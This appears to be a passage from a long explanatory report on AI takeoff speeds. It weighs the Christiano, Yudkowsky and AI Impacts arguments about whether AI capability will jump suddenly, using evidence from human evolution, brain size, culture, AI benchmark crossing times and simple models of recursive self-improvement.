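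AI developers aim for usefulness, so Christiano expects an AI at the chimpanzee stage to look nothing like a real chimpanzee. He thinks such an AI would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018.

AI Impacts adds that evolution may not have produced a jump in short-term physical and social success, which is what it was selecting for. It is unclear whether humans are further ahead of earlier hominids in such success than those hominids were ahead of less well-adapted animals. *Chimpanzee material culture* offers some support, finding that the technological gap between chimpanzees and human hunter-gatherers is "surprisingly narrow, at least for food-getting". AI Impacts infers that selection for human-like success could have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains and slightly worse versions of human abilities. That is plausible, but nobody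 knows whether a brain of that size could support those abilities.

Christiano also argues that the comparison can only teach us a limited amount. If his explanation is right, humans would have pulled ahead abruptly even if intelligence improves smoothly when someone is trying to improve it. The human case can therefore multiply the odds that intelligence is naturally jumpy by at most:

1 ÷ (prior probability of Christiano's explanation)

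For someone who started out thinking there was a 10% chance that intelligence is jumpy, the limits are:

| Prior probability of his explanation | Largest change in the odds | 10% rises to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 times | 11% |
| 50% | 2 times | 18% |
| 10% | 10 times | 53% |

Yudkowsky replied that theories that explain away the few awkward cases often deserve a low prior probability, which would put him near the bottom of the table. The limit also assumes that Christiano's account fully explains what happened, but Yudkowsky thinks it leaves out the most important part.

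### A few genes and many abilities

Yudkowsky agrees that evolution did not select either species for general usefulness, and that progress should look somewhat different when people aim for generality. But he says this doesn't explain how humans gained so many abilities so easily. Our ancestors' brains evolved for tasks like chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans. The same brains could also handle the physics, chemistry and metallurgy needed to build a nuclear plant, which none of those ancestors had practised.

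Natural selection works by adding genes, and Yudkowsky thinks it added fairly few between chimpanzee-like ancestors and humans. If so, some small change to a chimpanzee-like mind must make it capable in many fields at once. In his words, "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". This would be a fact about which minds are possible, so it would hold regardless of what evolution was selecting for, and AI researchers might find a similar change.

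He sketches one way this could happen. Chimpanzees already have imagination, concepts, and memory for events and skills, and adding some capacity for reflection might produce a human mind. An AI built this way could then run on 100 times as much hardware and think some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast, which no human brain could do.

This is a good answer to the claim that we can learn nothing about AI from the human case, but it doesn't show that the AI just before such a change would be useless. Yudkowsky himself noted in 2021 that GPT-3 and the game-playing program MuZero were less intelligent than a chimpanzee but handled a wider range of tasks than an animal at a similar stage would. Their training method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce its errors, and can learn a huge number of shallow patterns from large datasets. He accepts that this could make progress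 smoother than it was in evolution, but thinks nobody should assume that shallow systems will transform the economy before someone finds the deeper kind of generality.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply and asked whether simple changes to chimpanzees would make them much better at accumulating culture. A commenter replied that such changes obviously exist, since humans evolved. It is harder to say whether AI developers would overlook similar changes to their own systems. Evolution took a long time to produce these changes because it wasn't selecting for the ability to accumulate culture, whereas developers are actively looking for such improvements.

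Christiano's reply again depends on many people searching. In a conversation published by Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2021), he agreed that his view relies on AGI coming from mainstream research, meaning research that has had more work put into it than language models had in 2021. Ngo's critique made Ngo himself only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

### Brain size

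A related argument is that humans do so much more than chimpanzees mainly because they have bigger brains. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, puts the human brain at around four times the size of the chimpanzee's. Typical volumes are roughly 1,350 cubic centimetres for humans and 400 for chimpanzees, which is closer to three and a half times. If size alone explained the difference in ability, the developers of a chimpanzee-level AI could reach human level by buying about four times as much computing power. A commenter on Econlib went further, saying that ten times as many neurons would put a mind far beyond the human range.

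AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware were so useful, developers would already be using a lot of it. Hardware could cause a jump only if the chance to benefit from it appeared suddenly, for example because someone had found a much better algorithm.

Yudkowsky doesn't accept the simple version of the argument either. Selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain were enough to make a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner. He thinks most of the difference lies in the brain's algorithms, even though a human brain looks much like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain with a larger prefrontal cortex. Comparisons with other animals also suggest that brain size is a poor guide to ability. McGrew (2013), in *Is primate tool use special?*, notes that some researchers consider the New Caledonian crow equal or superior to the chimpanzee in elementary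 technology, though the crow's brain is far smaller.

Differences between people give the argument little support. Yudkowsky gives a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ, so brain size statistically accounts for about 9% of the variation in IQ. Some of that could come from childhood nutrition or disease. Some people have brains 25% larger than others, but they aren't superintelligent.

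#### What growing brains suggest

Yudkowsky infers from the growth of hominid brains that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, selection would favour a smaller brain and the saved energy would go elsewhere, but hominid brains grew. Similarly, more efficient lamps can make light so cheap that people end up spending more on lighting.

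This suggests that hardware and algorithms can make each other more valuable in AI too. But as Yudkowsky says, we can learn very little from it about how much an AI with fixed algorithms would gain from more hardware.

He also sees no sign that improving hominid minds became much harder as they got smarter. He puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. Brain size seems to have grown at a steady or moderately increasing rate over that time. The mathematics of selection also limits how small the benefit of each improvement could have been. If a mutation gives its bearers a fitness advantage *s* in a population of *N*, then approximately:

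chance that it spreads to everyone = 2*s*

generations needed = 2 ln(*N*) ÷ *s*

A mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000 has a 6% chance of spreading through the population, which takes about 875 generations. Mutations with much smaller benefits would usually disappear. Mutations that depend on one another have to spread largely in sequence. If 300,000 generations separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, there was time for only about 340 such mutations one after another, although many independent ones could have spread at the same time.

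These limits support Yudkowsky's view that evolution didn't have time to design a completely new brain. But in his 2013 paper, he also says that selection on intelligence may have become much stronger in hominids. If so, the large gap between humans and chimpanzees could have come from a lot of selection with ordinary returns, rather than a little selection with enormous returns. That weakens his later claim that a small change produced the gap. The paper provides better evidence that progress didn't slow down than that it jumped.

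Even steady progress could leave little time between a useful AI and a superhuman one. Yudkowsky imagines engineers taking eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*. He would be astonished if they took another ninety years to reach human level, because evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. He calls human intelligence the icing on the chimpanzee cake, since the two species share most of their brain structures.

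Christiano admits that engineers might find the earlier stages much easier than evolution did and the last stage only slightly easier. He considers this unlikely because no evidence points to that pattern. But engineers can already easily build machines that do some things animals find hard, such as arithmetic, so the time evolution took at each stage is weak evidence of how long engineers will take.

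### Language and accumulated culture

AI Impacts also raises the possibility that humans owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and shared knowledge. No single human could build a nuclear reactor without what earlier generations had learned.

Pope (2023) develops this explanation in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He was responding to the idea that training will create something inside an AI that learns much faster than the training process itself, just as human civilisation advanced much faster than evolution. Pope says that what other animals learn in their lifetimes disappears when they die, so only genetic changes carry over. Once humans could pass on much of what they had learned, their abilities grew at the speed of learning, which is far faster than evolution.

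Critics objected that many animals already pass things on without genes. Some teach their young or let them learn by imitation, and beavers leave dams behind. The critics argued that if this were enough for rapid progress, other species should have progressed rapidly too. Pope replied that in those species the amount parents can pass on has reached a limit.

Suppose natural selection adds one unit of ability per generation, and parents can also pass on at most 50 units by example. After 1,000 generations, the young have 1,050 units, 1,000 of them from genes. If each generation can instead add ten units to a growing store of knowledge, the young have 11,000, even though their genes improve no faster.

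If this explains the human jump, AI may not make a similar one. Developers can copy what one AI has learned to another, and they already train AI on the knowledge people have written down. *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* points out that Pope is claiming human history supports neither side, rather than that it supports gradual progress.

The cultural explanation still requires some change in the brain that let humans store more knowledge than other animals, and this could have been a small genetic change of the kind Yudkowsky describes. *Beyond social learning* (2021) argues that human culture depends on people's ability to innovate as well as to learn from one another. Some archaeologists think that cumulative culture developed gradually from several social and mental abilities, which would fit a series of smaller steps better than one decisive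 change.

Yudkowsky had considered the cultural explanation in 2013. He accepted that humans may have crossed a one-time threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge. But he doubted that humans had already gained most of what sharing knowledge can offer. People can't transfer complete skills directly from one brain to another, whereas AIs could. He also asked why the printing press brought such large gains if speech and writing had already provided most of the benefit.

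One of Pope's readers made a similar point about existing human knowledge. Early humans had to build their culture slowly, but an AI that became able to understand and extend human writing could draw on thousands of years of work at once. This could happen even to an AI trained on human text, because it might absorb many facts long before it can combine them into new discoveries.

### Evidence from apes and from AI

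AI Impacts thinks the arguments from hominids and brain size are weak, but says further research could make them convincing. It asks whether individual humans are radically better than apes at particular mental tasks, and whether evolution could have selected for those tasks indirectly. It also asks how much of human success comes from individual ability rather than from sharing innovations, and how strongly brain size affects important skills.

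A large human advantage on tasks where culture gives little help would support Yudkowsky, particularly if geneticists traced it to a few genetic changes. If they found that strong selection had acted on very many genes, the step from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans would look less like a small change. Yudkowsky notes that such selection would also make it more plausible that individual humans are vastly smarter than chimpanzees, so this evidence could weaken one part of his argument while supporting another.

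The closest equivalent in AI would be a small design change that greatly improved performance in many unrelated fields, with the same data and computing power. Yudkowsky said many abilities seemed to "click" together between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger, so this isn't a clear example of such a change. Christiano said a big practical application from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would count against his view.

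Even a clear case of this kind would not show how useful the earlier system had been. If that system could already do much of the work that people do, weaker AI would have transformed the world before the new design arrived, even if the new design were as big an advance as the one from chimpanzees to humans.

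## Other reasons proposed for a sudden jump

The comparison with chimpanzees is one of many arguments for a jump. AI Impacts and Christiano each listed the ones they knew, and the lists largely overlap. Some of these arguments are about things that could start a jump, such as a discovery that suddenly makes AI far more capable. Others are about things that would only make a jump bigger if one were already happening, so they give no reason to expect one.

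Christiano and AI Impacts were both partly guessing what their opponents thought. In a LessWrong discussion, *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, a colleague of Yudkowsky's said that his side had been busy and that its views had many parts, so nobody should take its silence for agreement. Yudkowsky later replied that he had never held some of the views on Christiano's list.

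### One missing insight

If a technology is simple, people may find it in one or two steps, and if it is also valuable, each step brings a lot of progress at once. Some people suspect that intelligence is like this, and AI Impacts lists a few of their reasons. Evolution found intelligence fairly quickly, and many other kinds of intellectual work may require almost nothing beyond the mental moves needed to play Go. Deep learning may even be the right algorithm already, needing only more hardware and some adjustments. But in that case the discovery has already been made, and further progress would mostly depend on how fast developers add hardware.

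AI Impacts replies that jumps have been rare even though people have invented many simple things. If an ordinary technology has a 3% chance of passing a given level in a jump, and a simple one is five times as likely to do so, the simple one's chance is still only 15%. AI Impacts would find the argument compelling if it learned both that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps that earlier searches missed.

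Christiano calls the missing insight a "secret sauce". In the essay that Yudkowsky and Christiano quote, he says the pattern doesn't seem common in history. He adds that past applications of AI, which he considers the closest comparison, have depended relatively little on key insights. He asked the other side for its best examples.

Yudkowsky's answers included nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' wind tunnel and the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models. He also named AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and did far better than specialists expected. He supposes that all its parts had precedents scattered around the field, but thinks only DeepMind knew how to put so many together.

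AlphaFold 2 shows that one team can get far ahead of the rest, but it combined many parts rather than relying on a single simple algorithm. Teams build up the skill to do this over several projects, and DeepMind had already surprised the same specialists with the first AlphaFold. Rivals could therefore have had some warning about who was likely to make the next advance, though probably not about how large it would be.

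### A threshold for self-improvement

A person who doesn't know how to solve a problem can often learn, and can also learn better ways of learning. Christiano calls a similar property in AI *universality*. Given enough time, a universal system could keep improving its own thinking until it reached any level of ability. If AI systems lack this property now and later gain it, they must cross a threshold, and takeoff might begin there.

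Christiano thinks people who make this argument picture early AI as a person with an impairment that gradually shrinks to nothing. But designers can choose which abilities to give up. If universality is extremely useful, they will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it early, so the first universal systems will be weak. In 2018 he suspected that developers could already build one, but hadn't because it would be very slow and wouldn't improve performance. He said his reasons were too complicated for the essay, and that his case didn't depend on them.

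Yudkowsky finds it very plausible that the first general AI will have a simpler design than a chimpanzee's brain, but he objects that we can't infer from this how long it will stay weak. Suppose the first universal system takes a century to do what a human researcher does in a year. If its speed doubles every year, it will catch up with the researcher in a little under seven years. If its excited developers give it 100 times as much hardware, and it can use all of it well, it will catch up immediately. Christiano's argument about competition suggests that the developers would already have been using as much hardware as they could afford, but that is less likely if nobody knew beforehand that the design would work.

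The first universal system might also have abilities from the start that early humans lacked. Yudkowsky points out that when our ancestors began to think deeply, they couldn't write computer code, do exact arithmetic, or become superhuman at Go after a day of practice. Christiano's reply is therefore a reason to think universality is less likely to arrive late and bring great power with it, but it doesn't show that the weak stage would last for years.

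### Understanding that clicks

Another proposed reason is that everything in the world is connected to everything else, so a system might go quickly from understanding very little to understanding almost everything. AI Impacts doesn't list this argument. Christiano says he doesn't yet understand it and isn't sure it has any merit.

Yudkowsky says he is thinking of the core of skills that let our ancestors' brains handle so many new fields, not of a mind that suddenly grasps everything. This repeats the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

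Understanding could still seem to arrive suddenly simply because steady improvement on the parts of a task can produce a steep rise in success on the whole task. Suppose a task has ten parts, and a system fails unless it gets every part right. With a 50% chance of getting each part right, it completes the task about 0.1% of the time. At 80% it succeeds 11% of the time, at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time.

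On a task with only two parts, the same system's success rate would rise from 25% to 64%, then to 90% and 98%. Its developers would be selling it for short tasks well before it could do long ones. Anyone who tested it on the separate parts could predict the improvement, while people who looked only at the long tasks would be surprised.

### If nobody tries until late

Christiano's argument from competition applies only to things that people are trying to improve, so progress could jump if AGI arrived as a side effect of work on something else. He answers that people will see AGI coming and invest heavily in it.

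Yudkowsky agrees that AGI won't be an accident, because he thinks it is much easier to build on purpose, and he expects it to come from a project that is openly trying to build it. He also expects it to be a research prototype far more advanced than anything on sale, because turning a prototype into a product takes so long. Customers could then see a large jump even if the researchers had seen steady progress in the laboratory.

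A more plausible version of this argument is that people will be trying, but most of the money will arrive late. In 2021 Christiano estimated that the world was spending around $10 billion a year on AI research, and he expected this to rise to something like trillions. He said that a big enough leap in spending in a single year would move him towards Yudkowsky's view.

### Copies of a trained system

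Building the first AGI might take a huge effort, but copying it would take almost none. AI Impacts distinguishes three uses of computing power: searching for a design that works, training a system of that design, and running the trained system. Searching probably takes much more than training, and training takes much more than running. So by the time someone has enough hardware to find and train an AGI, they will have enough to run very many copies.

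The arithmetic for a language model shows how large. These models handle text in *tokens*, which are often short words or parts of words. A common approximation is that training takes about six calculations per token for each of the model's adjustable numbers, and running the model takes about two. Hardware that trained a model on *D* tokens can therefore process about 3*D* tokens in the same time by running it:

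number of copies = 3*D* ÷ (*T* × *s*)

Here *T* is the length of the training run in seconds, and *s* is the number of tokens each copy handles per second. The size of the model cancels out. Suppose a company trains a model on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days, and each copy handles 10 tokens per second. The same hardware can then run about 350,000 copies at once. Models usually use hardware less efficiently when generating text than when training, so the real number might be several times lower, but the company would still gain a large workforce in a day.

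AI Impacts replies that this is normal for software. When someone writes a better audio player, millions of computers can run it immediately, but each already has a player that is only slightly worse. Suppose each copy of last year's AI does nine units of useful work a day, and each copy of the new one does ten. Replacing 350,000 old copies raises the total from 3.15 million units to 3.5 million, or about 11%. The percentage would be the same if only one copy were in use, because copying multiplies the old system's work as much as the new one's.

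If the old AI did no useful work, the total would go from nothing to 3.5 million units. Copying can therefore greatly magnify the effect of a jump in quality, but something else has to cause the jump. AI Impacts says the argument from copying rests on a confusion and fails unless there is already some other large discontinuity. It considers the argument about training hardware similarly weak, though it thinks it is more likely to have missed a stronger form of that argument.

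The reply works only if a slightly worse AI is already in use. Christiano expects this because he thinks deployment times will shrink gradually as AI improves. Yudkowsky expects rules to prevent many useful systems from being deployed, as in his example of self-driving cars. If he is right, the new copies would often have no earlier AI to replace, and deployment would speed up suddenly once an AI could act without anyone's permission.

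### A high starting point

The first example of a new technology can score highly on some measure straight away. AI Impacts mentions that the first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and that nobody had to build one the size of an albatross first. Aeroplane width hardly matters to society, but the first AGI might score highly on a measure that does.

AI Impacts gives a few reasons why AGI might be especially likely to start at a high level of capability. It would be an unusually new kind of technology. Its mature form would be far beyond anything we have now, which might suggest that its first form would be impressive too. It might also be hard to build a version that works but works badly. AI Impacts says it doesn't understand the basis for this last claim well enough to explain it.

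AI Impacts mainly replies that an important new ability would also cause a jump in some broader measure, and such jumps are rare. It gives the same reason for leaving first appearances out of its data. It also knows of no general pattern in which technologies that later become very important make larger jumps when they first appear, though it had not searched for one. It adds that even if an ideal AGI would be much smarter than a person, people show that a lesser general intelligence can work, and that something can reach human level without quickly going far beyond it.

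AI Impacts would change its mind if someone found a technology that started high on an interesting measure without causing a jump in any broader one. It would also take the argument more seriously if history showed that valuable technologies tended to start high, or if someone gave better reasons to expect this of AGI.

AI Impacts' later historical research supplied some of that evidence. Aeroplanes and ballistic missiles started high when they first crossed the Atlantic, though the jump also appeared in a broader measure, the speed of crossing. It found no comparable jump for penicillin or optical fibre, which were also very valuable. These cases show that a valuable technology can start high, but not that most do.

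### Uneven skills

An AI has to be good enough at every part of a job before it can replace a person completely. By then it will probably be much better than people at some parts. For example, self-driving cars might become excellent at noticing bicycles long before they are safe enough to drive alone. When regulators allow them on the road, cyclists' safety could jump. AGI might bring similar jumps in many skills at once.

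AI Impacts replies that this should happen whenever one kind of system replaces another, and that such replacements are common but large discontinuities are rare. People can also use a machine's strengths before it can do the whole job. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars won't cause a jump in navigation. AI Impacts admits that people can't use every strength this way. A computer's fast reactions, for example, don't help much if a human still has to steer.

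This argument would be stronger if AI Impacts had overlooked a pattern of such jumps elsewhere. It says it could easily have missed them, because they look like the first appearance of something new or are hard to measure. AI Impacts would also reconsider if there were a special reason to expect the effect in AGI, particularly one that would still apply when people use AI as a tool.

Christiano discusses the related claim that if people are the bottleneck in a process, output might jump when the last human is removed. He expects that by then people will be improving the output only modestly, so removing them won't make much difference. Yudkowsky says this poorly describes how cars stopped needing horses or how Go programs stopped needing people, and that it has little to do with his own view.

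AI's skills have turned out to be very uneven. Margondai, Rader and colleagues report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that between 2023 and 2026 leading systems passed human experts on a growing set of well-defined tasks, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. People kept a clear advantage on truly new problems, on reliability over long tasks and on learning from few examples.

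This supports both the argument's premise and AI Impacts' main reply. People used AI for mathematics and programming before any AI could do everything. The remaining worry is about strengths that are useful only in combination. If a system has lacked one essential skill for years, gaining it could change the system a great deal, as in Yudkowsky's picture of a general AI that already writes code and masters games.

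### Competing with humans

AI might become much more valuable once it can compete with people. An employer choosing between a worker and a machine may have no use for a machine that is slightly worse than the worker, but may want thousands that are slightly better. Few technologies overtake anything as widespread and important as people. This is a form of the argument from payoff thresholds, but it gives a reason for the threshold to lie near AGI.

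AI Impacts replies that people vary too much for their level to be a single threshold, and that a machine will overtake the same person at different times on different tasks. Suppose an AI's skill at some job grows by 1% a month. If the best worker is twice as skilled as the worst, the AI needs almost six years to go from matching the worst to matching the best. If the best is only 5% better, it needs about five months. AI Impacts therefore says it would reconsider if people turned out to differ very little in some cognitive ability that matters for almost every task.

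Yudkowsky has long argued that the range of human intelligence is narrow. He places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on the full scale of intelligence, far from mice and chimpanzees. The usual argument for this view, as AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* describes it, is that the slowest and sharpest people have almost identical brains, so AI should pass from one level to the other "in a blink", without spending years as a useful but limited employee.

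AI Impacts explains in *The range of human intelligence* why it rejects this reasoning. New harmful mutations arise in every generation as natural selection removes earlier ones, so some variation in ability will remain no matter how hard it is to improve a brain. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but this doesn't mean adding a random part would make it better. Runners' bodies also have nearly identical designs, yet the fastest run a mile four times as fast as mediocre ones.

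The same page gives some evidence that mental performance also varies widely. In a 1957 study of laboratories, the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for students, a third of entrants scored zero and one person scored 100. AI Impacts doesn't know how much of these differences comes from general ability rather than training. Its explanation also limits what AI Impacts can conclude, because if variation is expected in any case, the size of that variation is weak evidence about how fast AI will progress.

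#### How long AI took to cross the range

A more direct test is how long AI has taken to go from beginner level to the level of the best people. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts this at about 49 years for chess. The period starts in 1957 with a program rated around 800, typical of a beginner, though that rating comes from a chart that gives no source. It ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated human, had 2851.

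*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for early Go programs, which did not play in tournaments. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) counts the program Chinook as reaching the top in 1994, when the world champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of illness after six drawn games against it. The computer game StarCraft has a less definite end point. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) uses a 2018 victory over a strong professional who was not the world's best player.

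Image recognition is the fastest case. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers a test in which programs name the objects in photographs, with five guesses for each photograph. The researcher and a few friends took the test to find a beginner's score. The five of them got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The top human score, about 95%, came from one person who had practised.

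| Task | First attempt to beginner | Beginner to top human level | Dates of the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years | 1957–2006 |
| English draughts | about 4 years | about 38 years | about 1956–1994 |
| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years | before 1987–2017 |
| StarCraft | about 0 years | about 21 years | 1998–2018 |
| ImageNet | over 14 years | 3 years | 2012–2015 |

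If Yudkowsky's picture were right for these tasks, programs would have taken a long time to reach beginner level and then crossed the human range quickly. Only ImageNet follows that pattern, and its human range is probably too narrow, because few people practise naming photographs and nobody knows how well the most talented could do. The other four tasks are games, which may be exceptions. The first column also leaves out the decades people spent developing computers before anyone could write the first program.

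The result in medicine is less clear. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson studied programs that look for eye damage caused by diabetes. Specialists detected 82% of cases on average and correctly cleared 95% of healthy patients. A 1996 program detected 88% but cleared only 84%. In 2016, a Google program detected 97.5% and cleared 93.4%. Johnson says progress from just below expert level to slightly above it took about ten years, but these two programs are twenty years apart.

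Even after that, some programs were worse than specialists. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a test of seven programs on the same 311,604 images from American veterans. They detected between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders. The best published result can move through the range of human performance well before the products clinics can buy do.

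#### Fast crossings at the top

Progress through the range of human ability can be slow overall but fast at the end. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that Go programs took twenty years to get from losing to children, even with a large head start, to beating everyone, but only six months to get from never having beaten a professional to dominating the world champion. The six months matter more to anyone who cares only whether a machine can beat professionals.

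General AI might also cross the range faster than these programs did. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, suggested that human ways of thinking may gain more from extra hardware than chess programs do. Chess programs gained 30 to 60 rating points each time their hardware doubled, while she roughly estimated that doubling a human brain would add about 300.

Her estimate starts from human brain size, which has a standard deviation of about 10%, so doubling a brain is a change of about seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. Given a correlation of about one third between brain size and intelligence, doubling would raise intelligence by around two standard deviations, which she equates to about 300 chess rating points.

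A beginner and Kasparov are about 2,050 rating points apart. A chess program would need 34 to 68 doublings of hardware alone to close that gap, while a system that scaled like the brains in Grace's estimate would need about seven. Grace calls the correlations behind that estimate problematic, and they don't establish that a bigger brain causes better chess. The calculation still shows why decades of slow progress in chess may be a poor guide to an AI that works differently.

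#### Crossings in the 2020s

More recent measurements suggest that AI now crosses parts of the human range in a few years. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* uses scores on technical and scientific tests to put people and AI models on a single scale. The best models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in the relevant field in 2025. If the trend continues, they will reach the level of the very best people in about October 2027, about five years after they passed average people.

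On this scale, an average person scores 0.55, an expert 2.54 and a top performer 4.53. Experts are as far below top performers as they are above the average person, which counts against a very narrow human range. These numbers are not robust, though, because most groups of people have only two to four test scores and the lab had to leave out eight tests on which people do well and AI does badly. When it included those tests, average people scored higher than experts.

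The lab's follow-up, *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), separates skills that the single scale combines. Models have passed every group of people on scientific knowledge, but the researchers say this may reflect recall more than skill at doing science. On long, multi-step tasks, the best models were reaching the level of skilled generalists in late August 2026, and the researchers expected them to pass committees of experts by mid-2027.

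AI also improved quickly at abstract puzzles. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 solved about 3% of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles of which ordinary people solve 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025). Sixteen months later, *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* found that the best AI systems had probably passed the average person, though not the experts, on a broader measure of such puzzles. In four of its ten runs, the statistical model placed these systems below the average person.

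These crossings are much faster than the ones in chess and Go, but fast progress is not necessarily a break in the trend. The time AI takes to cross the human range depends on both the width of the range and the speed of progress, so a short crossing alone doesn't show that the range is narrow. A single threshold is also less likely because models reach human level at different times for different skills. They passed people in scientific recall years before they could match them on long tasks, so an employer's choice between a person and a machine would have depended on the job and the year.

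## Whether AI that improves AI would cause a jump

People usually call the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion *recursive self-improvement*. Two researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for a loop that runs without people or that makes growth faster than exponential. Feedback in the first, weaker sense has existed for a long time, but nobody has shown that a loop in either stronger sense has begun.

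Christiano agrees that AI improving AI will eventually produce runaway growth, but he doesn't think it gives a separate reason to expect a jump. As in his main argument, he expects that someone will have an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone has one that is great at it. AI research should therefore speed up slightly, then noticeably, then enormously. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar sequence at the company behind the Claude models. Its staff first used chatbots to write short pieces of code, and later agents that could write and edit whole files.

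AI Impacts replies that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast and lasting enough to dominate. Better computers, for example, help engineers design better computers. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has taken ever more research effort, because new ideas get harder to find. AI Impacts said the argument could be strong if someone gave a good reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, or if a quantitative model of the relationships involved predicted very fast growth.

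Yudkowsky thinks AI is exceptional because the software would edit itself. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he wrote that history has many examples of people reinvesting their gains, but almost none of anyone redesigning their own neural circuitry. People have improved their tools enormously while using much the same brains. An AI that rewrites its own code also changes the system doing the rewriting. He expected this loop either to stall quickly or to accelerate sharply, because steady progress would need diminishing returns of just the right strength.

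In 2021 he used his example of the nuclear pile to make a related objection to Christiano. If each split atom leads to 0.999 further splits, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it keeps growing. He said the mediocre self-improver might come only a month, or even an hour, before the great one.

If self-editing software has no precedent, the historical base rate of discontinuities is a poor guide to its effects. But the lack of precedent doesn't show whether self-improvement would keep accelerating or slow to a stop, which depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

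### The simplest model

Let *A* be the level of AI software and *R* the total amount of research done so far, with both equal to 1 at the start. Suppose that

*A* = *R*^*r*

The exponent *r* is the return to research. Doubling all the research ever done multiplies the software level by 2^*r*. Now suppose AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to its software level. With suitable units of time:

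d*R*/d*t* = *A* = *R*^*r*

The growth rate of *R* is (d*R*/d*t*) ÷ *R*, or *R*^(*r* − 1), and *A* grows *r* times as fast:

growth rate of *A* = *r* × *R*^(*r* − 1)

As research accumulates, this growth rate falls if *r* is below 1, stays constant if *r* is exactly 1, and rises if *r* is above 1. For any *r* other than 1, the solution is:

*R* = (1 + (1 − *r*) × *t*)^(1 ÷ (1 − *r*))

If *r* is above 1, the first bracket shrinks to zero at time 1 ÷ (*r* − 1), when *R* and *A* become infinite. If *r* is below 1, the bracket keeps growing and *A* never becomes infinite. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential.

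Each doubling of *A* takes 2^((1 − *r*) ÷ *r*) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the later ones take:

| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 512 years | 1,023 years | never |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 4.8 years | 25 years | never |
| 1 | 12 months | 1 year | 10 years | never |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 4 months | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
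| 2 | 8 months | 16 days | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

No real technology can become infinitely good, so *r* must eventually fall. The table shows that Yudkowsky and Christiano are each partly right. A modest increase in *r*, from 0.8 to 1.2, turns fading growth into explosive growth. But it only shortens the second doubling from 14 months to 11, so crossing the threshold doesn't cause a jump in the level of AI.

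How much warning people get depends on how long the first doubling takes. If it took a month instead of a year, all the times in the table would be a twelfth as long, and ten doublings at *r* = 1.2 would take about six months.

### People, experiments and computing power

The simple model assumes that AI does all the research. Suppose instead that AI does some of the steps almost instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast. At 80% it goes 5 times as fast, at 90% 10 times, and at 99% 100 times. Progress could therefore speed up a lot before AI replaces the last researcher, and METR (2026) criticised an early Anthropic risk report for overlooking this. Because the last few percent add the most speed, a steady rise in the automated share can make research speed up very steeply near full automation.

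Partial automation also weakens the loop. Suppose a 1% improvement in software makes research only *s*% faster, because people still do part of the work. Then d*R*/d*t* = *A*^*s*, and growth accelerates without limit only if *r* × *s* exceeds 1. If *s* is one half, *r* must exceed 2.

A fixed supply of computing power can hold research back in the same way. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. If a laboratory can run only a fixed number of useful experiments a month, smarter AI may choose better ones, but it can't run more. Once experiments are the only limit on research, *R* grows by the same amount each month and the growth rate of *A* falls, however large *r* is.

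Computing power will grow if better AI earns money that developers spend on chips. This creates a second feedback loop, which is slower because someone has to make the chips and build the data centres.

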